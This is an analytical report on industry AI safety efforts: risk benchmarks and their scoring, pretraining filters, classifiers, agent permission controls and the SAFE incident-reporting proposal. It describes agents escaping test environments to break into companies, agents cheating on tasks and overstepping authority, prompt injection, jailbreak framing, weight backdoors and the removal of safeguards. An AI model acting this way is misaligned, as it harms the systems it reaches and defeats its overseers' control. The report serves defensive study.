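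At least 24 other organisations supported NVIDIA and Microsoft, including security companies such as CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, model developers such as Reflection and AI21, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the named partners. The agreement is mainly between companies that make, protect or use open models, although Artificial Analysis applies it to closed models too.

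A company needs more than a shared list to decide which risks deserve its attention. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) argues that this depends on how the company uses the model. Hallucination matters a great deal when a model summarises search results, and perhaps not at all when it helps a novelist brainstorm. A bank and a children's tutoring service could therefore use the same definitions and tests and still reasonably choose different models.

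Members don't all have to adopt the same list, either. Bagehorn and colleagues point out that an organisation may have already classified its systems under another taxonomy and would have to redo that work if it switched. IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools, records how the entries in different taxonomies correspond and which tests apply to them. A coalition could maintain a similar table with much less effort than persuading every member to switch. But the table will only help if it marks inexact matches, such as that between confabulation and overreliance, as inexact.

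### Choosing the test items

The Safety Index combines five evaluations. Four are Artificial Analysis' versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether a model's refusals hold against common techniques for getting around them. For example, a model may refuse a plain request for malicious software but comply when the request is presented as a scene in a novel.

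Scale AI's *Fortress* shows how much work goes into a careful set of requests. It describes more than 1,010 requests written by experts, 500 of them public. The requests cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial offences. Scale AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers, paired each harmful request with a harmless one. For example, a request for help laundering money might be paired with a question about how banks detect it, and a model that reacts only to alarming words will refuse both.

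The testers then need to judge the models' answers. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives each harmful request its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions, which a panel of language models answers. For the money-laundering request, one question might be whether the answer names a workable way to hide where the money came from. This is more exact than asking whether an answer is "harmful", and much more reliable than searching it for phrases such as "I can't help", because an answer can contain such a phrase and still give the instructions.

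Model Risk Bench is much larger than the index. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, a machine-written news report, says it has more than 65 evaluations. According to Techkoll's *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker* (2026), the safety company Alice contributed seven open datasets based on real attacks, and Gray Swan contributed a dozen tests. A developer can use this range of tests to look for weaknesses before release and, as the launch material proposes, to measure whether further training has corrected them. A buyer choosing between models is more likely to want a single ranking, which the index provides.

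A model's safety ranking depends on which subjects the test covers. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that safety scores differed significantly between subjects as well as between models. A model that handles violence well and privacy badly will look safer in a test that omits privacy. The first Safety Index omits privacy, so a hospital that wants to protect patients' records should not rely on a high score from that index.

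### Turning the answers into one score

Artificial Analysis measures two rates for its index. The refusal rate is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the compliance rate is the percentage of harmless requests that it answers. The index includes compliance because a model that refused every request would otherwise come first. It combines the rates in a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals more weight because the harms are so serious.

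Suppose, for illustration, that the mean is a weighted average in which refusals count twice as much as compliance. With refusal rate *R* and compliance rate *C*, the score is (2*R* + *C*) / 3. A model that refuses nearly everything might have a refusal rate of 99% and a compliance rate of 20%, and would score 72.7. A balanced model with 90% on both would score 90.

The balanced model wins easily, but the result is less clear against a third model that is cautious but still useful. The table compares all three under different rules.

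| Model | Refusal rate | Compliance rate | Equal weights | Refusals count twice | Refusals count three times | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses nearly everything | 99 | 20 | 59.5 | 72.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Cautious | 98 | 70 | 84.0 | 88.7 | 91.0 | 81.7 |
| Balanced | 90 | 90 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The balanced model scores higher than the cautious one unless refusals count at least 2.5 times as much as compliance. That threshold is the balanced model's lead in compliance (20 points) divided by the cautious model's lead in refusals (8 points). The model that refuses nearly everything would beat the balanced one only if refusals counted almost eight times as much as compliance.

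The weight expresses how many needless refusals someone would accept to prevent one harmful answer, so no experiment can find the correct one. A school and a team of security researchers will choose different weights. Artificial Analysis has to pick one to produce a ranking, but a coalition that publishes both rates lets readers apply their own. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard avoids the problem by ranking models on how readily they give harmful answers and listing the rate of needless refusals separately.

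The last column uses the rule from HiveTrace, which ranks safety filters by the harmonic mean, 2*RC* / (*R* + *C*), of the share of harmful content a filter catches (*R*) and the share of safe content it lets through (*C*). A low value for either rate pulls the score down sharply. A model that refuses everything scores 0, compared with 66.7 under the weighted average that counts refusals twice. The harmonic mean is better at exposing a useless model, but it treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, which is hard to defend when one of them is help with a biological weapon.

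Small differences in score may also be due to chance. If a model refuses 90% of 500 harmful requests, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 2.6 percentage points either way. The 1.3-point gap between the cautious and balanced models in the table could easily disappear with a different set of requests. A published ranking should show these margins and treat models that fall within them as tied.

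### Open models without their filters

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services. It runs open-weight models locally, without any safety classifier (a filter for harmful requests and answers). It says this simulates how "a motivated actor could engage with each model".

The choice can decide the ranking. For example, a model might refuse 80% of harmful requests and answer 95% of harmless ones. A filter might then stop three-quarters of the harmful requests the model fails to refuse, but also block 4% of the harmless requests it would have answered. With the filter, the refusal rate rises to 95% and the compliance rate falls to 91.2%. If the refusal rate counts twice as much as the compliance rate, the score rises from 85.0 to 93.7.

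These two scores belong to the same model. If its developer published the weights, the model would score 85.0 on the index and rank below the balanced model, which scores 90. If the developer kept the weights closed and ran the filter on its service, the model would score 93.7 and rank above the balanced model. A reader would be wrong to conclude from the higher score that the closed company had trained a safer model.

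Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out, which a customer of a closed service can't do. Testing open models without the filter and closed services with it is therefore a fair way to compare what a malicious stranger could do with each. If anything, the comparison understates the risk from open models, because a determined attacker could also retrain a model to remove its refusals, and the index tests models as their developers released them.

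The same comparison can underrate the open model for a company that wants to deploy one. A bank that runs an open-weight model behind a good filter gets the protection of both. It needs to know how the model performs with that filter, which the ranking doesn't show.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends that companies report test results from before and after they add safeguards. The first set shows how much risk remains if the safeguards fail or someone bypasses them, and the second shows whether the safeguards work. A coalition could apply this to open-weight models by testing each one alone and then with a standard open filter that any member can install. Only the developer of a closed model can switch off its filters, so the coalition would need the developer's cooperation.

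Artificial Analysis partly does this. It has a separate chart for open-weight models, all tested without classifiers, so that chart is safer for comparing how well developers trained their models to refuse. It also distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the developer's API, the interface through which outside software uses the service. This helps show how much of a closed model's score comes from filtering, but not exactly what the model would have done alone, because a filter may block a request before the model answers it.

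### An earlier joint benchmark

MLCommons attempted shared safety tests before the Open Secure AI Alliance did. It is a consortium of researchers, engineers and practitioners from companies and universities, and has made benchmarks for the speed and accuracy of AI systems since 2018. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), its safety working group published a trial version of a common test. That version led to AILuminate, which grades general-purpose chat systems.

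The participants in AILuminate agreed on an assessment standard that lists the hazards to test, and on a common procedure for grading the answers. Like the Safety Index, it does not test for hazards outside its list. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also acknowledges that it uses single, artificial requests. A person might seek dangerous help over twenty messages, each harmless by itself, and AILuminate would not detect a model that eventually provides it.

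AILuminate's grades are relative. A good grade means that a system appears to present no more risk than a reference group of models available at the time. A system that gives harmful answers to 2% of the test requests looks good if the reference models do so 4% of the time. If developers improve and the reference rate falls to 1%, the same system looks poor. Relative grades encourage developers to keep up with each other, but they can't establish that a system is safe enough. MLCommons warns that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk.

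A percentage like the Safety Index score also depends on how hard the requests are, even though it looks more absolute than such a grade. A refusal rate of 95% on blunt requests may be worse than 85% on requests written by experts to get around a model's training. MLCommons, which is more candid about such limits than most benchmark publishers, lists three sources of substantial uncertainty: the sample of requests, mistakes by the model that evaluates the answers, and variation in how a system responds to the same request.

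MLCommons describes AILuminate as version 1.0, in rapid development. MLCommons is not a named partner in the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, and a developer can't convert an AILuminate grade into a Safety Index score. Separate benchmarks have some value, since one may reveal weaknesses in a model trained to do well on another. But each additional benchmark also gives developers another result to choose from when they advertise their best. Coalition members could prevent this by agreeing in advance which tests they will report, whatever the outcome.

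### Agents that exceed their authority

OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, and the Open Secure AI Alliance cited the break-in to justify its existence. A risk taxonomy from the alliance should therefore cover agents that do more than anyone authorised them to do.

None of the fifteen published examples clearly describes this failure. The closest is "malicious tool calls", under cybersecurity, which Artificial Analysis has left for a later version of the index. Deception might cover an agent that hides what it has done, but an agent can also exceed its authority openly. The taxonomy contains more than these examples, so it may well have a suitable entry. The first Safety Index doesn't test for this failure, although Artificial Analysis introduces the index by mentioning recent incidents in which models pursued their goals persistently and with harmful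 side effects.

Adding more harmful requests to the index would not close this gap, because a refusal test only records whether a model declines a harmful request. When an agent exceeds its authority, the person may have asked for something legitimate, and the agent chooses a harmful way to do it. A model could refuse every dangerous request in the index and still break into a server to get a file it needed.

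To test for this, a coalition would have to give an agent an ordinary task with clear limits, then make it tempting to cross them. For instance, an agent might have to repair a program using only one folder while a password that opens the rest of the system is visible. The harness would record each action, and the testers would calculate the share of runs in which the agent used the password. They would also have to measure how often the agent finished the task, because an agent that does nothing never exceeds its authority. These two rates correspond to refusal and compliance in the Safety Index, and the coalition would likewise have to decide how to weight them.

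Such tests take more work to build than lists of requests, since each one needs a working environment and a long task may go wrong in ways the designers did not foresee. But they are feasible. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already includes a related test with 25 scenarios, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An alliance whose members build harnesses and security tools is well placed to write more of these tests, and probably better placed to write them than to write questions about chemical weapons.

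### Tests that leak into training data

Publishing a test makes its results easy to check, but also makes the test likely to end up in developers' training data, whether or not they intend it. A model may then learn to refuse the requests in the test without becoming more likely to refuse similar ones, so its score will rise while its behaviour with real users stays much the same.

The risk is greater when a coalition distributes tests together with methods for improving a model, as with Model Risk Bench. If a developer trains and tests a model on the same requests, the improvement will look larger than it is. The developer should test the model on a separate set of requests that was never used in training.

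Scale AI keeps roughly half of its FORTRESS requests private for this reason, and Gray Swan keeps all its test items private. A partly private test can help reveal a leak. If a model refuses 98% of the public requests but only 85% of equally difficult private ones, it was probably trained on the public set. But outsiders have to trust whoever holds the private requests. A neutral organisation such as the Linux Foundation could hold them for a coalition, as long as the members who train models cannot see them.

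Private feedback to developers needs the same care. Techkoll reports that Artificial Analysis publishes results for businesses and gives model builders private reports. A report that identifies a weakness in how a model handles cyberattack requests helps the developer fix it, but one that includes the exact requests lets the developer prepare the model for the next test.

A test that never leaks can still stop being useful because models get better at it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* describes a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms and marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. The lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 requests that pair harmless questions with dangerous lookalikes, and marks it as saturated too. The lab has results for 81 models on each test.

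Before a coalition publishes its tests, it should therefore plan to replace them. A model may score lower on a new version only because its requests are harder. Running some older models on both versions shows how much of the change comes from the test. Publishing every individual answer, as was done for both sets in the Stanford records, also lets others look for mistakes in the judging.

### Who chooses, and what they leave out

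Artificial Analysis says its industry partners identified the harms of most concern. Several of those partners have an interest in the results. NVIDIA publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that run them, and Scale AI supplies one of the five evaluations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face, another partner, for $12.93 billion.

It isn't entirely clear how independent Artificial Analysis is of them. Techkoll, summarising NVIDIA's account, reports that Artificial Analysis applied parts of the taxonomy independently, but Artificial Analysis describes the taxonomy as "developed in partnership with NVIDIA, Microsoft". In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already launched an alliance with partners including NVIDIA and IBM to measure how well agents find and repair software vulnerabilities. It built the index for the alliance from partners'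 tests and other open ones.

Some evidence counts against the suspicion that NVIDIA arranged the Safety Index to suit itself. The index runs open-weight models without filters, which lowers their scores, including those of NVIDIA's own models. On the other hand, the index's initial list of harms omits prompt injection, on which NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did badly in Gray Swan's tests. The stated reason for starting with universally condemned harms is sensible and would be enough to explain the omission. But readers shouldn't have to guess, and a coalition can help by publishing who proposed each test, who paid for it and which proposals it rejected.

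Readers can also check how much a sponsor's choices affect the ranking by removing one evaluation at a time, changing the weight on refusals, and seeing whether the models stay in roughly the same order. If a company's model leads only when the company's own test is included, the lead is weak evidence that the model is safer.

Starting with undisputed harms lets competitors agree quickly, and nobody can dismiss a bad result as a difference of political opinion. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), an earlier standard set of safety tests, used SimpleSafetyTests similarly, as a rough "lower bound" of requests that everyone would consider harmful. A model that fails these tests has a serious problem, but one that passes may still manipulate lonely users or reveal private records.

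One item on the undisputed list, help with cyberattacks, is in fact disputed. Artificial Analysis counts it among harms that have no legitimate use, but staff at Hugging Face had to show a model real attack commands to investigate a break-in, and closed services refused the requests. A test would reward those refusals if it classed such requests as harmful and penalise them if it classed the requests as harmless. The members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have unusually good material for writing test cases for this, and they have already argued publicly that the refusals were a mistake.

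When members disagree about a harm, they could still agree on how to measure it and let others judge the results. To test for bias, for example, they could send a model the same job application under different names and publish how often its recommendation changes. They wouldn't have to agree first on an acceptable rate, and they could leave the result out of the combined score. A company choosing a model to screen job applicants would learn more from that figure than from the entire first Safety Index.

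## Building safeguards that every member can use

A developer that finds a weakness with a shared test can address it by changing the data the model learns from, training the finished model further, or putting controls around it. Members of a coalition can build many of these safeguards once and share them. The Open Secure AI Alliance describes its purpose as building an "open defensive stack" of models, tools and techniques. The stage at which a safeguard is added largely determines who can remove it.

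### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when developers train it on an enormous collection of text. If they remove the text about making pathogens more infectious, the model should learn little about the subject, and nobody who downloads the weights can extract information it never learned.

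In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The team included researchers from EleutherAI, a research group that later joined the alliance, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They listed terms common in biology papers with possible weapons uses. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent those documents to a classifier, a small model that sorts text, so that ordinary biology could be kept. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

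The researchers then trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked them about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on the questions that were hardest to guess, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

Next, the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Even training on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which a customer might do innocently, quickly undid those added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

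Two later studies tested models of different sizes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. For their largest model, this reduced medical knowledge as much as cutting training compute to one seven-thousandth, while removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting it to about one-thirtieth. The filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one.

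Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the pretraining data of models that predict protein properties (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). Larger models lost more of their ability with viral proteins and almost none with others. But the researchers could restore the lost ability by training the models on the removed sequences.

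| Study | Models | Subject left out | Main effect | What restored the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language models, 6.9 billion parameters | Biology with possible weapons uses | Chance-level scores on the questions hardest to guess | Long retraining, or supplying the information with the question |
| Rathi and Radford | Language models, 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | Medical learning slowed 7,000-fold at the largest size | Retraining, but with ten times the resistance of a leading method for removing knowledge afterwards |
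| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein models, 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins | Worse predictions for viral proteins only | Retraining that cost at most about $80 |

The $80 is for the largest protein model. By the usual estimate of training costs, it buys less than half a percent of the computing used to train that model. Maiwald and colleagues also calculate that someone with suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for under $100. They take the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* to be roughly the amount of retraining needed to restore the lost knowledge.

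Suitable text for retraining is much harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the research dataset they used for retraining, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and that dangerous material might be harder still to assemble. The protection therefore depends mostly on the text being scarce. This may be why filtering looks weaker in protein models, since viral sequences are in public databases. Scarcity also matters to any coalition that shares a filter, because an organized archive of everything the filter removed would save an attacker most of the work. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the filtered text.

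The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this, but no defence in the study withstood retraining and supplied information together. Filtering also seems to do little about toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these tendencies, unlike technical knowledge, don't depend on precise facts found in only a few documents. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this often made the model better at the biology questions.

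*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found similar weaknesses in Evo 2, a genetics model whose developers had excluded some viral genomes, although the paper's evidence on virulence comes from a single virus. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It concludes that filtering works best for entire fields of science or engineering, but leaves open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful abilities are closely linked, as in hacking and computer defence.

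That is awkward for the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members want models that understand attacks. Filtering makes more sense for biology, where most of them would lose little. Yet none of the contributions that NVIDIA named in July and August is a filter for hazardous pretraining text. The Nemotron Coalition would be a natural place to build one, because its members supply data before a model is trained. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks such filtering among the most durable defences, but advises developers to combine it with others.

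### Training better behaviour into a finished model

Most organisations will never pretrain a model. They download one and, if they change it, they do so by post-training, so shared post-training data can help many more of them than a pretraining filter can. The data may be conversations with good answers or simulated tasks that score the model on how well it behaves.

The safety company Alice, which contributed seven datasets to Model Risk Bench, has made both. Business News This Week's *Alice Collaborates with Inflection AI and AI21*, which carries Alice's own announcement, describes two projects with NVIDIA's open models. Inflection AI, which makes the conversational assistant Pi, wanted its version of Nemotron 3 Super to flatter users less and avoid encouraging unhealthy attachment. Because such problems may appear only over a long conversation, Alice invented more than 20 characters,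 some vulnerable and some deliberately manipulative, and used them in extended exchanges with the model. Training on this material raised Pi's alignment score by 30%, with needless refusals at 1.6%.

Inflection says it also cut unacceptable responses on child safety from 19% to 1% by post-training Nemotron 3 Super. That would be a large improvement, and a small company probably could not have made it without someone else's model. But both firms have products to promote, and the figures are less exact than they look. A 30% rise could mean that a score went from 50 to 65 or from 70 to 91. If the child-safety test had 100 requests, one unacceptable response would be consistent with a true rate of unacceptable responses as high as about 5%.

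AI21, which trains language models for businesses, wanted an agent that could ignore instructions hidden in a document and still finish the job. Alice's simulated tasks rewarded both, so the model couldn't earn a good score by refusing to work. AI21 used the tasks on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and reports that resistance to hidden instructions rose by 41 points.

In Gray Swan's tests, this model failed within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan may have tested a version without AI21's training, but both results could be true of the same version. If a model resists 83% of single attacks and each attempt is independent, its chance of resisting 15 in a row is 0.83 to the fifteenth power, or about 6%, so it fails at least once about 94% of the time. An agent can therefore still be unsafe to expose to a persistent attacker even after a real 41-point gain.

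Post-training is also easy to damage by accident. In a joint paper summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks. The company that made the change would notice nothing wrong, so anyone who adapts a shared model needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

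### Screening requests and answers

A separate classifier is easier to replace than a model's training. The classifier is a second, usually smaller model that scores each request or answer for signs of harm, and the deployer decides which scores trigger a block. When a new kind of misuse appears, someone can update the classifier within days without changing the main model.

Several members have published classifiers or tools for running them. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reports that on 4 August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight safety classifier that handles more than one kind of input. Its licence lets anyone use and change it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for enforcing a deployer's policies. A Chinese technology report, IT之家's *助力 AI 管控*, says that Cisco's additions to Model Risk Bench include models that look for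 insecure code, suspicious tool use and personal information.

Members can share a classifier and advice on setting it, but one threshold won't suit everyone. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 requests a day and 10 are harmful. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be about harmful requests. The bank might reasonably log most flagged requests and block only those with the highest scores, while a children's service using the same classifier would block far more.

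Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is developing another kind of monitor with NVIDIA. It checks for harmful intent in a model's internal activity, which is the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. The monitor could flag problems that aren't obvious in the text. Open-weight models have an advantage here because deployers who run the model themselves can read those numbers, while customers of a closed service normally can't.

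### Checking the files and repairing the software

People who download a model need to trust the file before they can consider how the model behaves. Developers long stored weights in Pickle, a format that can hold program instructions as well as data, so opening a malicious file could run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Hugging Face created Safetensors to prevent this. A Safetensors file contains a plain index listing each block of weights and its position, followed by the weights themselves. The format has no place for instructions, so the program that opens the file has no code to execute.

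The weights in a safetensors file can still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret cue. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model revealed a software project's credentials when the cue appeared. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

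Digital signatures deal with part of this problem. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to confirm a model's origin before they test its behaviour, and to record a missing signature as an open risk. But a valid signature only shows that the file is the one its publisher released, so the check will still pass if the publisher put the backdoor there.

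Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, signs patches for the ordinary open-source software that surrounds every AI model. Its engineers use AI to look for vulnerabilities, write a patch and adapt it to the older version that a customer already runs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that has put off an upgrade for fear of breaking something else can therefore fix the vulnerability without upgrading, and the signature shows that nobody has altered the patch in transit.

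Not every member can use all of these safeguards for free, because Red Hat sells Lightwell as an annual subscription. Techzine reports that fixes also go to the wider open-source community, so people without a subscription should benefit when they install the next public version, but they may not get patches for older ones. Futurum Group's *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B* describes a risk that open source will split into a trusted tier for those who pay and an unsupported one for everybody else. Charging is normal for a company that sells security, but a coalition that promises tools to defenders everywhere still needs to provide for those who don't subscribe.

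Microsoft's MDASH, a harness that coordinates several specialised agents, works one step earlier by finding the bugs. Some agents look for possible flaws in a program, others debate whether each flaw is real, and the system then tries to prove that an attacker could exploit it. The proof spares maintainers from sorting through hundreds of plausible but false reports. Because the proof would be just as useful to an attacker, a member that runs MDASH on someone else's code has to keep the results private until a fix is ready.

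Besides MDASH, the alliance has vulnerability-finding systems from Capital One, Cloudflare, Visa and Wiz, according to NVIDIA's August list. Different scanners may well find different bugs, but running all five on the same code would show whether defenders need them all. If one or two catch nearly everything, engineers at the other companies could fix those bugs instead.

### Controlling what an agent can do

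An agent needs controls on its actions as well as its words. A small insurer might use an agent to read claims and make payments, and a claimant could send it a letter with a hidden instruction to pay him $50,000. Post-training makes the agent less likely to obey, and a classifier may spot the instruction, but both can fail.

The payment system should verify which program sent a request before accepting it. SPIFFE is a standard for giving software a verifiable identity, and SPIRE is the software that implements it. When the insurer's agent starts, SPIRE checks facts about it, such as which machine it is running on, and issues a certificate in its name. The payment system verifies the certificate cryptographically, much as a browser verifies a website, and does not respond to an impostor without one. A stolen certificate is of limited use because it soon expires.

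Stopping the $50,000 payment takes a permission rule as well as an identity check, because the request really does come from the insurer's agent. Amazon contributes Cedar, a language in which the insurer could write a rule that this agent may pay up to $500 without a person's approval. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so the wording of the letter can't override it. NVIDIA's OpenShell adds a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Digital Watch's *NVIDIA introduces infrastructure-level security model for autonomous AI agents* explains that OpenShell applies these limits outside the model and the application, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

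NOOA, NVIDIA's research framework, is meant to make the agent itself easier to inspect. According to The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Forms 37-Member Open Secure AI Alliance and Open-Sources NOOA Framework* (2026), a developer writes the whole agent as one Python class, which groups data with the operations, called methods, that use it. In the insurer's case, a field might store the total paid today, and one method might be ordinary code that sends a payment. Another method could contain only a written description of a task. The language model would use that description as its prompt and complete the task while the agent is running. Type annotations specify what the model must return, such as an amount and a reason.

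Because everything is in one place, a programmer can review a change to the agent, test it and trace the agent's steps with familiar tools. NVIDIA warns that NOOA can run code written by the model, which might delete files or send out private data. NOOA has some checks against this, but they are "not a containment boundary", according to its documentation. The insurer would still need to isolate NOOA with OpenShell or by other means.

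In NVIDIA's published capability result for NOOA, the framework used OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 and scored 86.8% on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities. This suggests that the structure doesn't severely limit a capable agent. The result provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch more mistakes in an agent built this way, which is the claim that matters for safety. Members could test that claim by giving programmers two versions of the same faulty agent.

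Finally, someone needs to notice when the controls fail. Uber has published parts of a system that reconstructs an agent's activity, including the prompt, reasoning, tool calls and results. NVIDIA says it covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day at Uber. Most sessions get only a quick check, while suspicious ones are analyzed more deeply. The records also help with investigating incidents, but their main purpose here is to let staff stop an agent in time.

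### How much of this the alliance started

Most of the contributions that NVIDIA named at the launch existed before it announced the alliance on 27 July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) is dated 8 April, and Hugging Face had developed Safetensors well before then. IBM (2026) began selling Lightwell on 8 July. The Hacker News found a version of NOOA dated 22 July.

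| Contribution | Status before the launch | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Already in use; moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 | Anyone |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Established; its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, recognised it as mature in 2022 | Anyone |
| OpenShell | Public by March 2026 | Anyone |
| Lightwell | Announced in May 2026, on sale in July | Subscribers; others get fixes through public versions |
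| NOOA | A version existed five days earlier | Anyone, as a research preview |
| MDASH | NVIDIA's announcement gives no starting date | NVIDIA's announcement does not say that the code is open |
| Shieldstral | Not yet released; published eight days after the launch | Anyone |
| Model Risk Bench | Not yet released; published in December 2026 | Anyone |

NOOA may have been written with the launch in mind, and Mistral is very unlikely to have designed and trained Shieldstral in eight days. GitLab, which joined in October, also openly describes its participation as "an extension of work GitLab is already doing", and points to agents that already have their own identities, restricted tools and auditable actions (GitLab, 2026).

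A list of compatible tools could save a hospital months, even if the tools are old. But an evaluator measuring what the alliance has added shouldn't count Safetensors, because the file format existed before the alliance was announced. Better evidence would be tools that members made compatible, products they opened because they joined, or gaps they assigned someone to fill.

There is some evidence that members are building shared safeguards. Okta is writing examples of how agents inside OpenShell can connect securely to business software, and Cisco's DefenseClaw adds a governance layer to OpenShell. Model Risk Bench, with data and tools from several companies, is the clearest joint product. Much of this work is built around NVIDIA's software, which is convenient for members that already use it, but shared safeguards should also work for members that don't. At launch, the alliance had no shared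 code repository, and NVIDIA maintained NOOA itself.

### Who keeps the safeguards on

Anyone who holds a model's weights can still remove its built-in safeguards and run it without the external ones. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough retraining and data, so developers can only hope to make removal sufficiently difficult. People have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

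The alliance's supporters can fairly reply that many deployers don't want to remove safeguards. Inflection and AI21 used their access to the weights to make a model safer. A small clinic that runs an open-weight model for privacy would presumably want the model to refuse dangerous requests and protect patients' records, but it has nobody who could build a classifier or write permissions for an agent. Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledge that developers often distribute open-weight models as files alone, so the clinic has to know which safeguards are missing before it can look for them.

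Members could help the clinic more by changing what it downloads than by adding another tool to the list. They could distribute a signed model with a classifier, a sandbox and sensible permissions, all switched on by default. The clinic could still deliberately change these safeguards, but someone who forgot about safety would get the protected version.

The value of such defaults depends on the harm. Suppose 990 of 1,000 deployers keep them and ten strip them out. If the danger is that agents leak customers' data by accident, the defaults protect nearly everyone. But if the danger is that someone will use the model to help make a pathogen, the risk comes from the ten. Only pretraining filters offer much protection against those ten, because the filtered knowledge is missing from every copy of the model, and even they only make that knowledge harder to put back.

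## Reporting incidents and near misses

When a safeguard fails, the company that ran the agent learns something useful to everyone with a similar agent. Ordinary software has a routine for sharing such knowledge, in which someone reports a flaw, the maker issues a patch, and a public catalogue gives the flaw a number. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that this routine doesn't suit agents. If a model finds and uses a password it should never have reached, there may be no faulty code to patch, and the same agent may behave well the next time it gets the same task.

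Companies can still share an account of what the agent did, what it could reach and which control should have stopped it. The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to collect such accounts. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft proposal, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for public comment on 4 August.

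### What members would report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three events that a member would have to report:

- an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- it breaches confidential information;
- it keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, the agent's "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a company couldn't avoid reporting by showing that the agent had mistaken a real server for part of a simulation. That rule closely fits the incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models left their test environments and broke into real companies.

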